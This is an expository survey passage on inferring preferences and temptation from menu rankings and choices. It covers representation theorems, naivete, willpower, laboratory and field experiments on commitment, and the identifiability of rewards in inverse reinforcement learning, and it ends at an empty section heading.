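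Ahn and Sarver show that the first axiom holds exactly when every taste behind the menu ranking also appears in her choices, and the second exactly when every taste in her choices also lies behind the ranking. With both axioms, then, the two lists of tastes match. The observer takes the probabilities from the choice frequencies and rescales the utility in each state so that its product with the new probability is unchanged. Their Theorem 2 states what remains undetermined: two representations fit the same pair of data sets if and only if, after relabelling the states, they have the same probabilities and their utilities differ by one positive multiplier common to all states and a constant for each state. (They must also break ties in the same way.)

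A common multiplier lets the observer compare gains across moods. If the diner usually wants salad, running out of steak on a steak evening lowers her reward twice as much as running out of salad on a salad evening. If she usually wants steak, running out of salad on a salad evening lowers her reward eight times as much as running out of steak on a steak evening.

These comparisons assume that her beliefs match the frequencies, which the data cannot fully check. A diner might think she will want salad one evening in five, by a margin of 4, when she actually wants it four evenings in five. She would rank menus exactly as a diner who usually wants salad and knows it. She would satisfy both axioms, and the observer would put her margin at 1 instead of 4. Ahn and Sarver defend matching beliefs to frequencies by arguing that observed choices are a physical benchmark. This is reasonable, but the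 match is still a normalisation.

The axioms do detect a taste that she overlooks completely. If she sees no value in advance in adding salad to a steak menu but then orders it one evening in ten, she violates the second axiom. The observer learns how often the overlooked taste occurs but not how strong it is, because no ranking of menus reflects it. Her ranking may change once she discovers the taste, so the observer has to collect the ranking before then.

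Theorem 2 does not cover temptation, because it assumes that a larger menu is never worse. Ahn and Sarver leave temptation and regret to later work. Our dieter violates the second axiom because adding the burger to {salad} lowers the menu's value from 4 to 1, even though she always eats the burger from {salad, burger}. She also violates what Ahn and Sarver call consequentialism, the condition that two menus are equally good if the agent makes the same choices from them. She eats salad from both {salad} and {salad, fish} but ranks the second menu lower.

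The frequencies must also come from menus that the observer assigns independently of the agent's tastes. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out that when 90% of the people offered a menu choose option *a*, we can generalize this to the whole population only if those people are representative of it. The same problem can arise with one person who picks her own menus. If a dieter commits to salad on days when she expects a strong craving, the observer sees her choose between salad and fish only on easier days, and will overestimate her resistance to temptation.

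### Agents who mispredict themselves

Most people who struggle with temptation probably don't foresee their behaviour perfectly. Ahn, Iijima, Le Yaouanq and Sarver defined this error in terms of choices in a 2019 article, and Sarver presents their results in the lecture slides *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete* (2024). Suppose someone would rather commit to salad than to fish, prefers {salad, fish} to {fish}, and then eats the fish. If options she doesn't choose have no effect on her, she must have preferred the larger menu because she wrongly expected to eat the salad.

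The general definition compares each menu with a commitment to whatever the agent actually chooses from it. She is sophisticated if she is always indifferent between the two. She is naive if she always finds the menu at least as good as that commitment, and strictly naive if she sometimes finds it better.

For a Strotz agent, the observer can now recover three utilities. Singleton menus give *u*, larger menus give the later utility she anticipates, *v̂*, and her choices from menus give her actual later utility, *v*. Each has its own scale. Unless *v* is the exact opposite of *u*, she is naive if and only if *v̂* ranks lotteries as some weighted average of *u* and *v* does. A naive agent therefore knows in which direction her later utility will depart from *u* but may underestimate how far.

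In the standard model of present bias, a person multiplies all future payoffs by a factor β at the moment of choice and expects that factor to be β̂. She is naive if β̂ is at least β.

Sarver gives an example in which the difference β̂ − β is a poor measure of naivete. Two people can put their wealth of 1 into a locked account that pays 2% interest, or keep it in an open account that pays 3% on whatever they leave there. Ann has β = 0 and β̂ = 0.9, and Beth has β = 0.9 and β̂ = 0.98. Both would spend everything from the open account at once. Ann foresees this, because 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1, so she locks her money away and ends up with 1.02. Beth expects to save, because 0.98 × 1.03 is more than 1, so she chooses the open account and ends up with 1. Ann's error about β is more than ten times Beth's, but only Beth turns down a commitment that would have helped her.

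Sarver therefore calls one person more naive than another if she turns down every beneficial commitment that the other turns down. For present bias, this holds when her β̂ is at least as high as the other's and her β is at least as low, or when the other is sophisticated. Neither Ann nor Beth is more naive than the other by this definition, because each makes mistakes that the other would avoid.

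### What a gap between anticipated and actual choice identifies

When choices are random, a single lunch can't show that a prediction was wrong. *Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) measures the prediction as a probability. The observer offers the agent a choice between the menu {salad, fish} and a lottery that gives her salad with probability κ and fish otherwise, and finds the κ at which she is indifferent. If she is a random Strotz agent, this threshold is her anticipated probability of eating salad. The observer compares it with how often she actually eats salad. The threshold indicates naivete if it is above that frequency, sophistication if the two are equal, and pessimism if it is below.

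If the agent faces only one kind of temptation, varying in intensity, tests on pairs of options are enough to establish sophistication. If it faces several kinds, the observer needs to test larger menus.

The method identifies a prediction error only if the random Strotz model is right. Each dieter below values {salad, fish} at 2.5 on the scale where salad is 4 and fish is 2, so each has a threshold of one quarter.

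| Dieter | Expects to eat salad | Eats salad | Le Yaouanq's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never resists, predicts correctly | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | Sophisticated |
| Never resists, too optimistic | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 | Naive |
| Has self-control costs | Always | Always | Pessimistic |
| Enjoys having a virtuous option | Never | Never | Naive |

The dieter with self-control costs predicts her own choices perfectly. Her threshold is low because resisting the fish is unpleasant. Le Yaouanq proves that, with two options, such costs can explain almost any apparent pessimism. The exception is someone who sees no value in having the salad available and yet sometimes eats it.

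Self-control costs cannot account for apparent naivete, though. They lower the threshold, so if the threshold still exceeds the actual frequency, the frequency she expects must exceed the actual one by at least as much. The measured gap is a lower bound on her error. The dieter who enjoys having a virtuous option on the menu, as in Kopylov's model, is a more serious problem because she makes no error. Le Yaouanq treats her pattern of choice as evidence of naivete, and nothing in these two data sets disproves that interpretation.

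Definitions that compare a menu with a commitment to what she chooses from it need changing if unchosen options can hurt her. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) propose a separate definition for agents with self-control costs. The simplest inference still holds in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where adding salad to {fish} improves the menu only if she expects to choose the salad. If she prefers {fish, salad} to {fish} but then eats fish, she was wrong about what she would choose.

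A hidden taste for flexibility can also look like naivete. Le Yaouanq's example is someone deciding whether to commit to going to the gym. Suppose that on four days in five she is well and exercise is worth 1 more to her than staying at home, and that on the fifth she is ill and it is worth 1 less. She goes half the time when well and never when ill. If staying at home is worth 0, committing to exercise is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and keeping the choice is worth 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. Her threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, but she goes to the gym on only 40% of days, so she appears badly overconfident even though she has predicted everything correctly.

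If the observer can see when she is ill, they can run the test separately for healthy days. Otherwise, they can try to elicit her threshold after she knows whether she is ill but before she has to resist staying at home. Neither remedy works if she finds out whether she is ill at the same moment she has to resist.

To avoid the problem, Le Yaouanq ran an experiment about memory, where it is clear what people want. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, Le Yaouanq found the winning probability at which each participant was indifferent between this arrangement and a lottery for the same prize. Choices were naive for 56% of participants, sophisticated for 29% and pessimistic for 15%. This is good evidence that many people overestimate themselves, but the proportions may well differ for temptation, because forgetting to log in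 is not the same as giving in to a craving.

### Temptation as a limit on willpower

*Willpower and compromise effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) uses the agent's advance ranking of single options and her choices from menus, and doesn't need her to predict anything. From each menu, she chooses the option with the highest *u* among those whose temptation utility is at most *w* below the menu's highest, where *w* is her stock of willpower. She can resist temptation up to that limit with no loss of utility, but not beyond it. In the paper's example, a customer who has reserved an economy car is offered upgrades at the rental desk. She ranks the economy car first, a mid-size car second and a luxury car third, and their temptation utilities are 0, 2 and 4.

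| Willpower | Choice from economy and mid-size | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mid-size | Luxury |
| 3 | Economy | Mid-size |
| 5 | Economy | Economy |

With willpower of 3, she turns down the mid-size car when it is the only upgrade, but takes it when the luxury car is also available. When the luxury car is on the menu, choosing the economy car would take more willpower than she has, so she compromises on the mid-size. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent never reverses like this, because it chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*, and removing an unchosen option doesn't change which one that is. Such a reversal in choices from menus is therefore evidence against their model, even without data on choices of menus.

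The data determine the order of *u* and part of the order of *v*. If she ranks *y* above *x* but chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*}, then *x* must be more tempting by more than *w*. Several choices together can reveal more. Suppose she ranks four options *y*, *x*, *z*, *t*, from best to worst, and chooses *t* over *z*, *z* over *x*, and *y* over *t*. The first two choices mean that *t* is more tempting than *z*, and *z* more tempting than *x*. *t* is more tempting than *z* by more than *w*, but it is not more tempting than *y* by more than *w*, because she chooses *y* over *t*. So *y* must also be more tempting than *z*. This leaves two of the 24 possible orders of temptation, one with *y* first and the other with *t* first.

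The size of *w* is meaningful only relative to *v*, because doubling both changes none of her choices. At the extremes, the data also do little to show which model is right, because with plenty of willpower she chooses like someone without temptation, and with none she chooses like a Strotz agent. Masatlioglu and colleagues also show that, apart from ties, an agent with Gul and Pesendorfer's utilities *u* and *v* makes the same choices as one with no willpower and temptation utility *u* + *v*. These data therefore cannot establish that our dieter resists temptation.

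Separating a limit on willpower from a cost that rises steeply is harder still. One of their axioms requires the choice from two combined menus to rank, by *u*, between the choices from each. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an agent whose self-control cost is the square of the gap in temptation:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| x | 5.5 | 0 |
| y | 2.5 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 |
| t | 0 | 2.5 |

She picks *x* from {*x*, *z*} and *y* from {*y*, *t*}, but from all four options she picks *z*, which has a lower *u* than both *x* and *y*. No agent with a fixed limit could make these three choices. However, for any finite set of options, a suitably convex cost can reproduce every choice of an agent with a fixed limit, so the observer needs a rich set of options to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

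### Private information and scrutiny

The combination of data that Ahn and Sarver used can also work for agents who sometimes want fewer options. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* studies a physician who chooses which treatments to make available, receives a private report about the patient, and then picks a treatment. Later, the patient's true condition becomes known, and people may ask why she didn't pick the treatment that turned out to be best. Her value for a menu is

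V(A) = I(A) − K [ H(A) − I(A) ].

I(A) is the expected benefit when she uses her report, H(A) is what that benefit would be if she knew the patient's condition, and K is the intensity of scrutiny. In the example, patients are equally likely to be of either type, and the report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. A favourable report raises the chance of type 1 to 0.6, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.4.

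| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Without the experimental treatment, I is 6 and H is 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. With it, I rises to 6.5 but H rises to 10, so the menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is above one third, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available, even though it would help her patients on average.

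A physician's ranking of menus does not separate K from the quality of her information. A physician with K = 1 values the two menus at 4 and 3. Her colleague has K = 3, but learns the patient's type for certain half the time and otherwise gets the same report. The colleague's I is 7 without the experimental treatment and 8.25 with it, so her values are also 7 − 3 × 1 = 4 and 8.25 − 3 × 1.75 = 3. The two physicians agree on every other menu as well, because the colleague's better information brings I closer to H, which offsets the harsher scrutiny. The ranking determines only a minimum pair, which consists of the least informative report and the lowest K that fit it. Here the physician with K = 1 has that pair.

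A physician's choices from menus reveal her information but nothing about K. The benchmark H(A) is the same whichever treatment she picks, so she always picks the best one given her report. Suppose each physician must choose between a risky treatment, worth 10 to type 1 patients and 0 to type 2, and a safe one, worth 7 to everybody. The physician with K = 1 is never more than 60% sure that the patient is type 1, so she always picks the safe treatment. Her colleague picks the risky one only when she knows that the patient is type 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

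Once the observer knows the information, the ranking of menus determines K. By the paper's Theorem 4, if the physician sometimes prefers a smaller menu, the two data sets together determine the information and K exactly, and the utility of outcomes up to scale and a constant.

As with Ahn and Sarver's diner, this assumes that she gets the information she expects. Suppose the colleague with K = 3 is overconfident, expecting to be certain half the time when she never will be. She ranks menus the same way as the physician with K = 1 and, because she gets only the ordinary report, also chooses treatments the same way. An observer would conclude that she predicts her information correctly and that K is 1.

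## Experiments that use menu choices to detect temptation

People who want to commit usually do, so nobody observes what they would have chosen if the tempting option had been available. This makes the self-control pattern, in which a person ranks a menu of two options strictly between each option on its own, hard to study empirically. Toussaert addressed this in a laboratory experiment by asking people to rank menus and then often giving them a menu other than their first choice.

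### A story during a tedious task

The subjects were 120 people at New York University. Each had ten minutes to write down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter looked at it in front of the group and expressed surprise. The subjects then learned that their main task was to spend 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, they would type in the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer.

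The temptation was to read the chosen story during the task. Anyone who read it could earn money on only four of the five answers. Subjects left the laboratory one at a time and did not know who had read the story, so they could not easily satisfy their curiosity afterwards.

Option 0 is working without the story, and option 1 is reading it. The menu {0} removed the box on the screen where a subject could enter a code to see the story. The menu {1} guaranteed the story, and {0, 1} let the subject decide during the task. Subjects ranked each menu from 1 to 3, with ties allowed. With probability 50%, they then got {0, 1} regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, subjects with a strict ranking got their first choice with probability 50%, their second with 30% and their last with 20%. Ranking a menu higher made it more likely, so subjects had an incentive to rank truthfully. But someone who ranked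 {0, 1} second still faced it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, before any paid swaps.

Subjects have no reason to report a tie under this procedure, since an indifferent subject loses nothing by ranking one menu above the other. Toussaert therefore also asked subjects what they would give up to replace their second choice with their first, and their last with their second. Some could offer money, from 1 to 50 cents, and others extra minutes on the task. A second classification treats anyone who would not offer the smallest amount as indifferent.

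| Ranking | Usual interpretation | By ranks alone | After the payment questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} > {0, 1} > {1} | Tempted, expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| {0} = {0, 1} > {1} | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| {0, 1} > {0} > {1} | Wants flexibility, leans to work | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| {0, 1} > {1} > {0} | Wants flexibility, leans to the story | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| {0} > {1} > {0, 1} | Dislikes having the choice | 6.7% | 8.3% |
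| {1} > {0, 1} > {0} | Prefers the story, tempted to work | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| {0} > {0, 1} = {1} | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |

There are 13 ways to rank three menus if ties are allowed, so random answers would put 7.7% of subjects in each row. The share of subjects who show the self-control pattern is far above that on both measures. Only three subjects show the pattern of a Strotz agent who knows she will give in, which is fewer than random answers would produce.

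### Expected and actual choices

A random Strotz agent, who never resists temptation and is unsure what will tempt her, can also produce the first ranking in the table. Unlike someone with self-control costs, she expects to read the story some of the time. Toussaert asked subjects how likely they were to read the story, but did not pay them for accuracy because that would have given them a reason to make their predictions come true. She paid them $2 for guessing what another subject with the same ranking would do.

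Of the 43 subjects who gave the self-control ranking, one guessed that the other person would read the story. Asked about themselves, 28 said they were very unlikely to read it, 12 said quite unlikely, two were unsure and one said very likely. Of the 43, 27 got the menu {0, 1}, and one of those 27 read the story. Among the other 60 subjects who faced the same choice, 15 read it.

So these people predicted themselves well. But the temptation was fairly weak. Only 16 of the 87 subjects who had the choice read the story, and only two of the 21 who wanted flexibility but leaned towards work did. Over the whole sample, about a quarter of subjects acted against their own prediction, in both directions.

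Fifteen of the 43 were also not fully confident that they would resist, so the random Strotz model could explain their choices. Toussaert's further test uses how much they would pay to replace {0, 1} with {0}. This amount should rise with curiosity if resisting lowers utility, and with the perceived chance of reading if it does not.

Subjects who said they were at least somewhat interested in the story would pay 20 cents on average, and the rest 7 cents. Subjects who admitted some chance of reading it would pay 13 cents, and those who thought it very unlikely 15 cents. When Toussaert held interest constant, subjects who were more confident that they wouldn't read the story paid more, if anything.

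The overall average payment of 14 cents could reflect only the expected loss from giving in. For example, a person who stands to lose $2 and sees a 7% chance of giving in would pay 14 cents. Toussaert estimated each subject's expected loss and found that it was close to the payment on average, but the two were almost unrelated across subjects. With 43 subjects, however, she could not rule out a strong relationship.

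Some direct evidence suggests that resisting temptation hurt subjects' performance. Of the subjects who got {0}, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who got {0, 1}. Subjects' rankings partly determined which menu they got, and after adjusting for this, the gap is about 19 percentage points and only marginally significant. On three of four measures, the loss was significant for subjects whose earlier plans or preferences conflicted with reading the story, and smaller and insignificant for the others. If the box on the screen had just been a distraction, it should have distracted both groups. However, the experiment was too small to measure such differences well.

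### Putting a price on temptation

The payments also give a rough estimate of both utilities in money. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a subject with the self-control ranking will pay *v*(1) − *v*(0) to move from {0, 1} to {0}, and *u*(0) − *u*(1) minus that amount to move from {1} to {0, 1}. These payments averaged 14 and 31 cents, respectively. Their sum, 45 cents, is the commitment gap, *u*(0) − *u*(1). The temptation gap, *v*(1) − *v*(0), is 14 cents, a little under a third of that. Both gaps are on the scale that *u* and *v* share under the representation theorem, measured here in cents.

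The exact ratio deserves little weight. The price list stopped at 50 cents, and eight of the 43 subjects were willing to pay that maximum to remove the story. Another 18 would not pay even one cent, although they had ranked {0} strictly first.

### How much of the demand is noise

Those 18 subjects may not have cared whether the story was available. Someone who doesn't care but ranks the menus strictly anyway will put {0} above {0, 1} about half the time, and the observer will record a self-control problem. Otherwise, the observer will record a taste for flexibility.

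We can use this symmetry to get a pessimistic estimate. By ranks alone, 25 subjects put {0, 1} first, {0} second and {1} last. If all of them were indifferent between {0, 1} and {0}, then about 25 of the 43 self-control subjects probably were too, which leaves 18 with self-control preferences, or 15% of the sample. The same subtraction after the payment questions leaves 15 subjects. Some people want flexibility, so the true share with self-control preferences is probably higher.

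Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, built this kind of check into a field experiment with more than 1,200 gym members. Members chose between an unconditional payment and a contract that paid the same amount only if they went to the gym often enough. They were also offered the same choice with a contract that paid only if they went rarely enough. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make someone want both. Take-up had little to do with how time-inconsistent members were, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made members more aware of such inconsistency. They attribute part of the demand to noisy valuations and part to mistaken beliefs.

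Noise biases an observer's estimate of *v*(1) − *v*(0) upward. Toussaert's subjects could name a positive price for their preferred menu or refuse to pay, but they could not name a negative price, so errors raise the average instead of canceling out. A person with no temptation can therefore appear to have a *v*(1) − *v*(0) of several cents. But noise alone would not explain why curious subjects paid almost three times as much as the others, so some of what Toussaert measured is very likely temptation.

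Demand for commitment also varies widely with the setting. Dean lists about twenty studies in which people could remove options from their own later choices. On average 45% did so, but the share ranged from under 10% to 93% across studies. Demand depends on price as well. In an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, cited by Toussaert, 59% of subjects wanted commitment when it was free and almost none did at 25 cents.

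Dean and McNeill found hardly any demand for commitment in a simulated workplace where people added up numbers. One contract paid 20 cents for at least 20 sums, another paid 40 cents for at least 50 and nothing for fewer, and a third offered both targets. Of 124 subjects, 35% showed a preference for flexibility. Only 6% showed one for commitment, fewer than random answers would produce.

It is also unclear whether the people who ask for commitment are those who most often give in. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, let people choose food in advance and change their choices later. Toussaert reports that those who committed were less likely to have switched to unhealthier food before. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found the opposite among data-entry workers in India, where those whose output rose most before payday were more likely to choose a contract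 that cut their pay if they missed a target. The food result is what we would expect if committers resist temptation with effort, or if the people who give in don't expect to. This result makes demand for commitment a poor measure of how often someone gives in.

### Temptation when the menu is chosen

Toussaert's subjects ranked the menus in the same session in which they could read the story, just after watching the experimenter react to it. Noor's objection to inferring *u* from singleton menus is fairly strong here, because the story may already have tempted them. Five subjects ranked {1} first, {0, 1} second and {0} last. They may have judged the story to be worth more than the money, or curiosity may have affected the ranking itself. Similarly, some of those who ranked {0, 1} first may have been reluctant to give up the story. If so, the experiment understates both the share of tempted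 people and the commitment gap.

In Noor's alternative, the observer asks the agent to rank the same options with longer and longer delays between the choice and its consequences, and takes the ranking she settles on as her considered one. This works if temptation fades faster with delay than considered judgement does.

Suppose a diner prefers salad to a burger by 3 on reflection, but the burger tempts her with a strength of 5 when the meal is immediate. Each day of delay multiplies the reflective preference by 0.9 and the temptation by 0.5. She picks the burger for lunch today. For lunch tomorrow, the preference is 2.7 and the temptation is 2.5, so she picks the salad, as she does at every longer delay. The observer concludes that she prefers salad on reflection, without assuming that she ever ranks menus free of temptation or that she wants to commit.

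The weak point is the assumption that temptation fades with delay. A craving for a burger may well be gone when lunch is a month away, but a smoker's attachment to cigarettes may not be. In that case, the long-run ranking still reflects temptation. People can also change their minds as the date approaches for other reasons. For experiments with delayed payments, Dean mentions the trouble of collecting a later payment, doubts about whether it will arrive, and expected changes in income. A person may also have learned something in the meantime. Using delay therefore replaces the assumption that the first choice is free of temptation with assumptions about how temptation and circumstances change over time.

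### Several tempting options in the field

Two options are too few to test set betweenness fully or to tell one temptation from several. Toussaert also ran a companion field study of a weight-loss challenge, in which the menus were lunch reimbursements that covered different ranges of food. Many participants wanted unhealthy food excluded, and the distribution of rankings was similar to that in the laboratory. She did not observe what participants ate, so the study cannot show whether they would have resisted the unhealthy food.

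A later design addresses both limits. Merone, Suchy and Toussaert (2025), in *Multidimensional Temptation*, planned to recruit 400 Oxford students for a challenge to eat less meat and fewer refined carbohydrates. Students are offered five free college lunches, with meals in three categories: plant-based and low in carbohydrates, plant-based and rich in carbohydrates, and meat or fish. Each student ranks seven versions of an ordering website, one for every combination of categories. Half get the unrestricted version for certain, and the others get a version that depends partly on their ranking. The researchers record what the students order and how many meals they collect.

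Seven menus are enough to distinguish between the two accounts of the dieter who fears cake and chips. The website that offers only carbohydrate-rich meals and meat corresponds to the menu {cake, chips}. If the student has one craving at a time, offering both categories should be no worse than offering either alone, provided the two are equally good as commitments. If temptations accumulate, the student should rank this website below the websites that offer only one of the two categories. Merone and colleagues also count how often each student would rather remove a category from a website.

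### How few questions are enough

Ranking seven menus is demanding, and an experimenter may need only part of the information the ranking provides. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out which parts of this information an experiment can recover. The experimenter first groups all strict rankings of the alternatives into types, putting rankings she does not want to tell apart in the same type. She then offers the subject several sets of alternatives and records the subject's favourite in each. The types are identifiable if, for some list of sets, these choices distinguish subjects of different types but not subjects of the same type.

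The alternatives can be anything that people rank, including menus. Call Toussaert's menus C for commitment, F for flexibility and S for the story. There are six strict rankings, and the self-control pattern is CFS. Suppose the experimenter wants to know only whether a subject has this pattern, so the other five rankings form one type. CFS and CSF both put C first, so she can separate them only by offering F and S without C. But that choice also separates FSC from SFC, which belong to the same type. Therefore, no list of questions identifies the two types without also separating rankings within one of them.

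Two questions, C or F and F or S, identify a slightly finer division:

| C or F? | F or S? | Possible rankings | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | F | CFS | Self-control pattern |
| F | F | FCS, FSC | Wants flexibility |
| C | S | CSF, SCF | Dislikes having the choice |
| F | S | SFC | Prefers the story, tempted to work |

The experimenter does not need to ask whether the subject would rather commit to working or to reading. A single question offering all three menus would not be enough, because CFS and CSF subjects would give the same answer.

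Kumar's general theorem treats rankings as points on a graph and links two of them if they differ only by swapping two neighbouring alternatives. Types are identifiable only if one can move between any two rankings of the same type by such swaps without leaving the type. The links between different types must also fit together. With three alternatives, this amounts to two rules:

- If the questions detect a swap of two alternatives at the bottom of the ranking, they must also detect a swap of the same two at the top, since only a direct comparison detects the first.
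- If they detect a swap at the top but not the same swap at the bottom, they must detect every swap at the top, since only a question with all three alternatives can do this.

With four or more alternatives, one question is relevant to many of these swaps, so Kumar adds conditions that link different parts of the graph.

If types are identifiable, exactly one list of questions identifies them with no unnecessary questions, and every other list that identifies them contains it. That list therefore costs the least, as long as adding questions never reduces the cost. For the seven Oxford websites, a full strict ranking requires all 21 pairwise comparisons. If the experimenter wants to know only whether a student would drop a given category from a given website, nine comparisons are enough: two for each website with two categories and three for the website with all three.

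Kumar takes a link between identifiability and incentives from earlier work by Azrieli and colleagues. An experimenter can reward people with one of the alternatives, chosen by their report and a random device. Such a scheme can make honesty never worse than lying, and sometimes better, if and only if the types are identifiable. No such scheme can therefore elicit only a yes-or-no answer about whether someone has the self-control pattern.

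Kumar's subjects have no ties in their rankings, but ties matter a great deal for temptation, because a person without temptation is indifferent between C and F, and one who always gives in is indifferent between F and S. The two-question test would sort a person without temptation into the self-control pattern or the taste for flexibility more or less at random. An experimenter needs prices or lotteries to separate these people and to measure how strong a temptation is.

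## What behaviour in a sequential problem reveals about reward

Most records of choice contain no rankings of menus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples such as workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case the observer has a log of situations and actions, and each action affects which choices come later. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the agent's reward from such a log. Even if the agent has a single reward and no biases or temptations, her behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined in that reward.

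### States as menus

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. She receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. She values a reward that comes one step later at γ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

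where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E averages over the possible next states. If she always takes the best action, V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) available in *s*.

This is the benchmark formula for the value of a menu to an agent without temptation. Each state offers a menu of actions, and taking an action also chooses the next menu. Someone who walks to the burger van, for example, has chosen the van's menu. The observer therefore sees choices from menus and choices of menus together, and has trouble separating them because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

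Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to 1964, when Kalman asked whether the optimal behaviour of a controller reveals the cost function behind it. Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000. They considered an agent who always takes a best action, and worked out which rewards fit her policy, meaning the rule that tells her what to do in each state. If the reward is a list R with one entry per state, it fits the policy π exactly when

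(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_a contains the transition probabilities under action *a*, and P_π those under the observed policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if she keeps to her policy. The inequality therefore means that she can't gain by switching to *a* for one step.

Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, as *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives and is zero in most states. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed to pick the agent's actual reward.

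### What softmax choices determine

An agent who sometimes takes a worse action reveals more, because the frequencies show how close the alternatives are. In the softmax model, the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / [ sum over b of exp(Q(s, b)/λ) ].

The temperature λ measures how erratic her choices are. If λ = 1 and one of two actions is better by 1, she takes it about 73% of the time.

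Economists and computer scientists arrived at this rule separately. The economists' version goes back to Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines. In it, each action has an extra random payoff that the agent sees and the observer does not. In the machine learning version, the agent receives a bonus for randomising. Kang proves that the two versions predict the same behaviour, given the right distribution of random payoffs and the right size of bonus. In the economists' version, the value of a state is found by taking the value of the best action under each draw of the agent's random tastes and averaging over the draws, which is Kreps's formula for someone who values flexibility.

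For a softmax agent, the value of a state is V(s) = λ log [ sum over b of exp(Q(s, b)/λ) ]. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Suppose the observer knows the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and has watched long enough to know every choice frequency. The only unknown on the right is then V. Cao and colleagues prove that we can replace V with any function *v* of the state and get a reward that leads to exactly the observed behaviour. Under that reward, *v* is the agent's true value function, so the observer can't learn anything about V from the behaviour.

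Two rewards obtained from different choices of *v* always differ by potential shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. It is as if the agent received Φ(s′) on arriving in a state and handed it back on leaving. Each payment cancels the next, so over an endless path the total reward changes by −Φ of the starting state, whatever she does.

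Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Conversely, the result of Cao and colleagues implies that every reward that produces a softmax agent's behaviour in a fixed environment is a shaped version of her true reward. Kang credits the classical identification result in econometrics to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who removed the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known.

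Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The choice frequencies in each state sum to one, so they provide only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* undetermined. One of these is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless, but the other *n* − 1 change how the rewards compare.

### Two rewards that produce the same behaviour

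Consider two states with two actions, stay and move, and a discount factor of 0.5.

| Action | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Return from 2 to 1 | 0 | −2 |

The first agent is indifferent everywhere. The second receives 1 for moving to state 2. Once there, she loses 2 if she returns at once, and if she stays for ever she loses 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is also 2. From state 1 this loss is one step away, so discounting halves it to 1, which cancels the reward for moving. She is therefore indifferent everywhere too, and both agents take each action half the time. The second agent's reward function is the first agent's plus a shaping term, with potential Φ = 0 in state 1 and Φ = 2 in state 2.

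At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty of 2 counts as 1.8 from state 1, so moving is worse than staying by 0.8. If the second agent always takes the best action, she now stays in state 1. If she is a softmax agent with λ = 1, she stays there 69% of the time, and when in state 2 she returns 69% of the time. The first agent still takes each action half the time. Someone who had seen the two agents only at a discount factor of 0.5 could not have predicted this difference.

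### An unknown temperature

If the observer doesn't know the temperature λ, the term λ log π(a|s) can have any positive scale, so the possible rewards include every positive multiple of every shaped reward. An agent who stays 69% of the time may prefer staying by 0.8 at a temperature of 1, or by 8 at a temperature of 10. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in those units. This is harmless for one agent, but it doesn't let us compare two agents, because the one who chooses more evenly may care less or may just be more erratic.

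In the limit of zero temperature, the agent always takes a best action and the frequencies stop carrying information. Skalse and colleagues describe the larger class of rewards that fits the behaviour in this case. We may assign any value to each state, provided the observed actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any positive amount. An agent who always stays in state 1 might therefore find moving slightly worse or much worse than staying.

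### A second discount factor or environment

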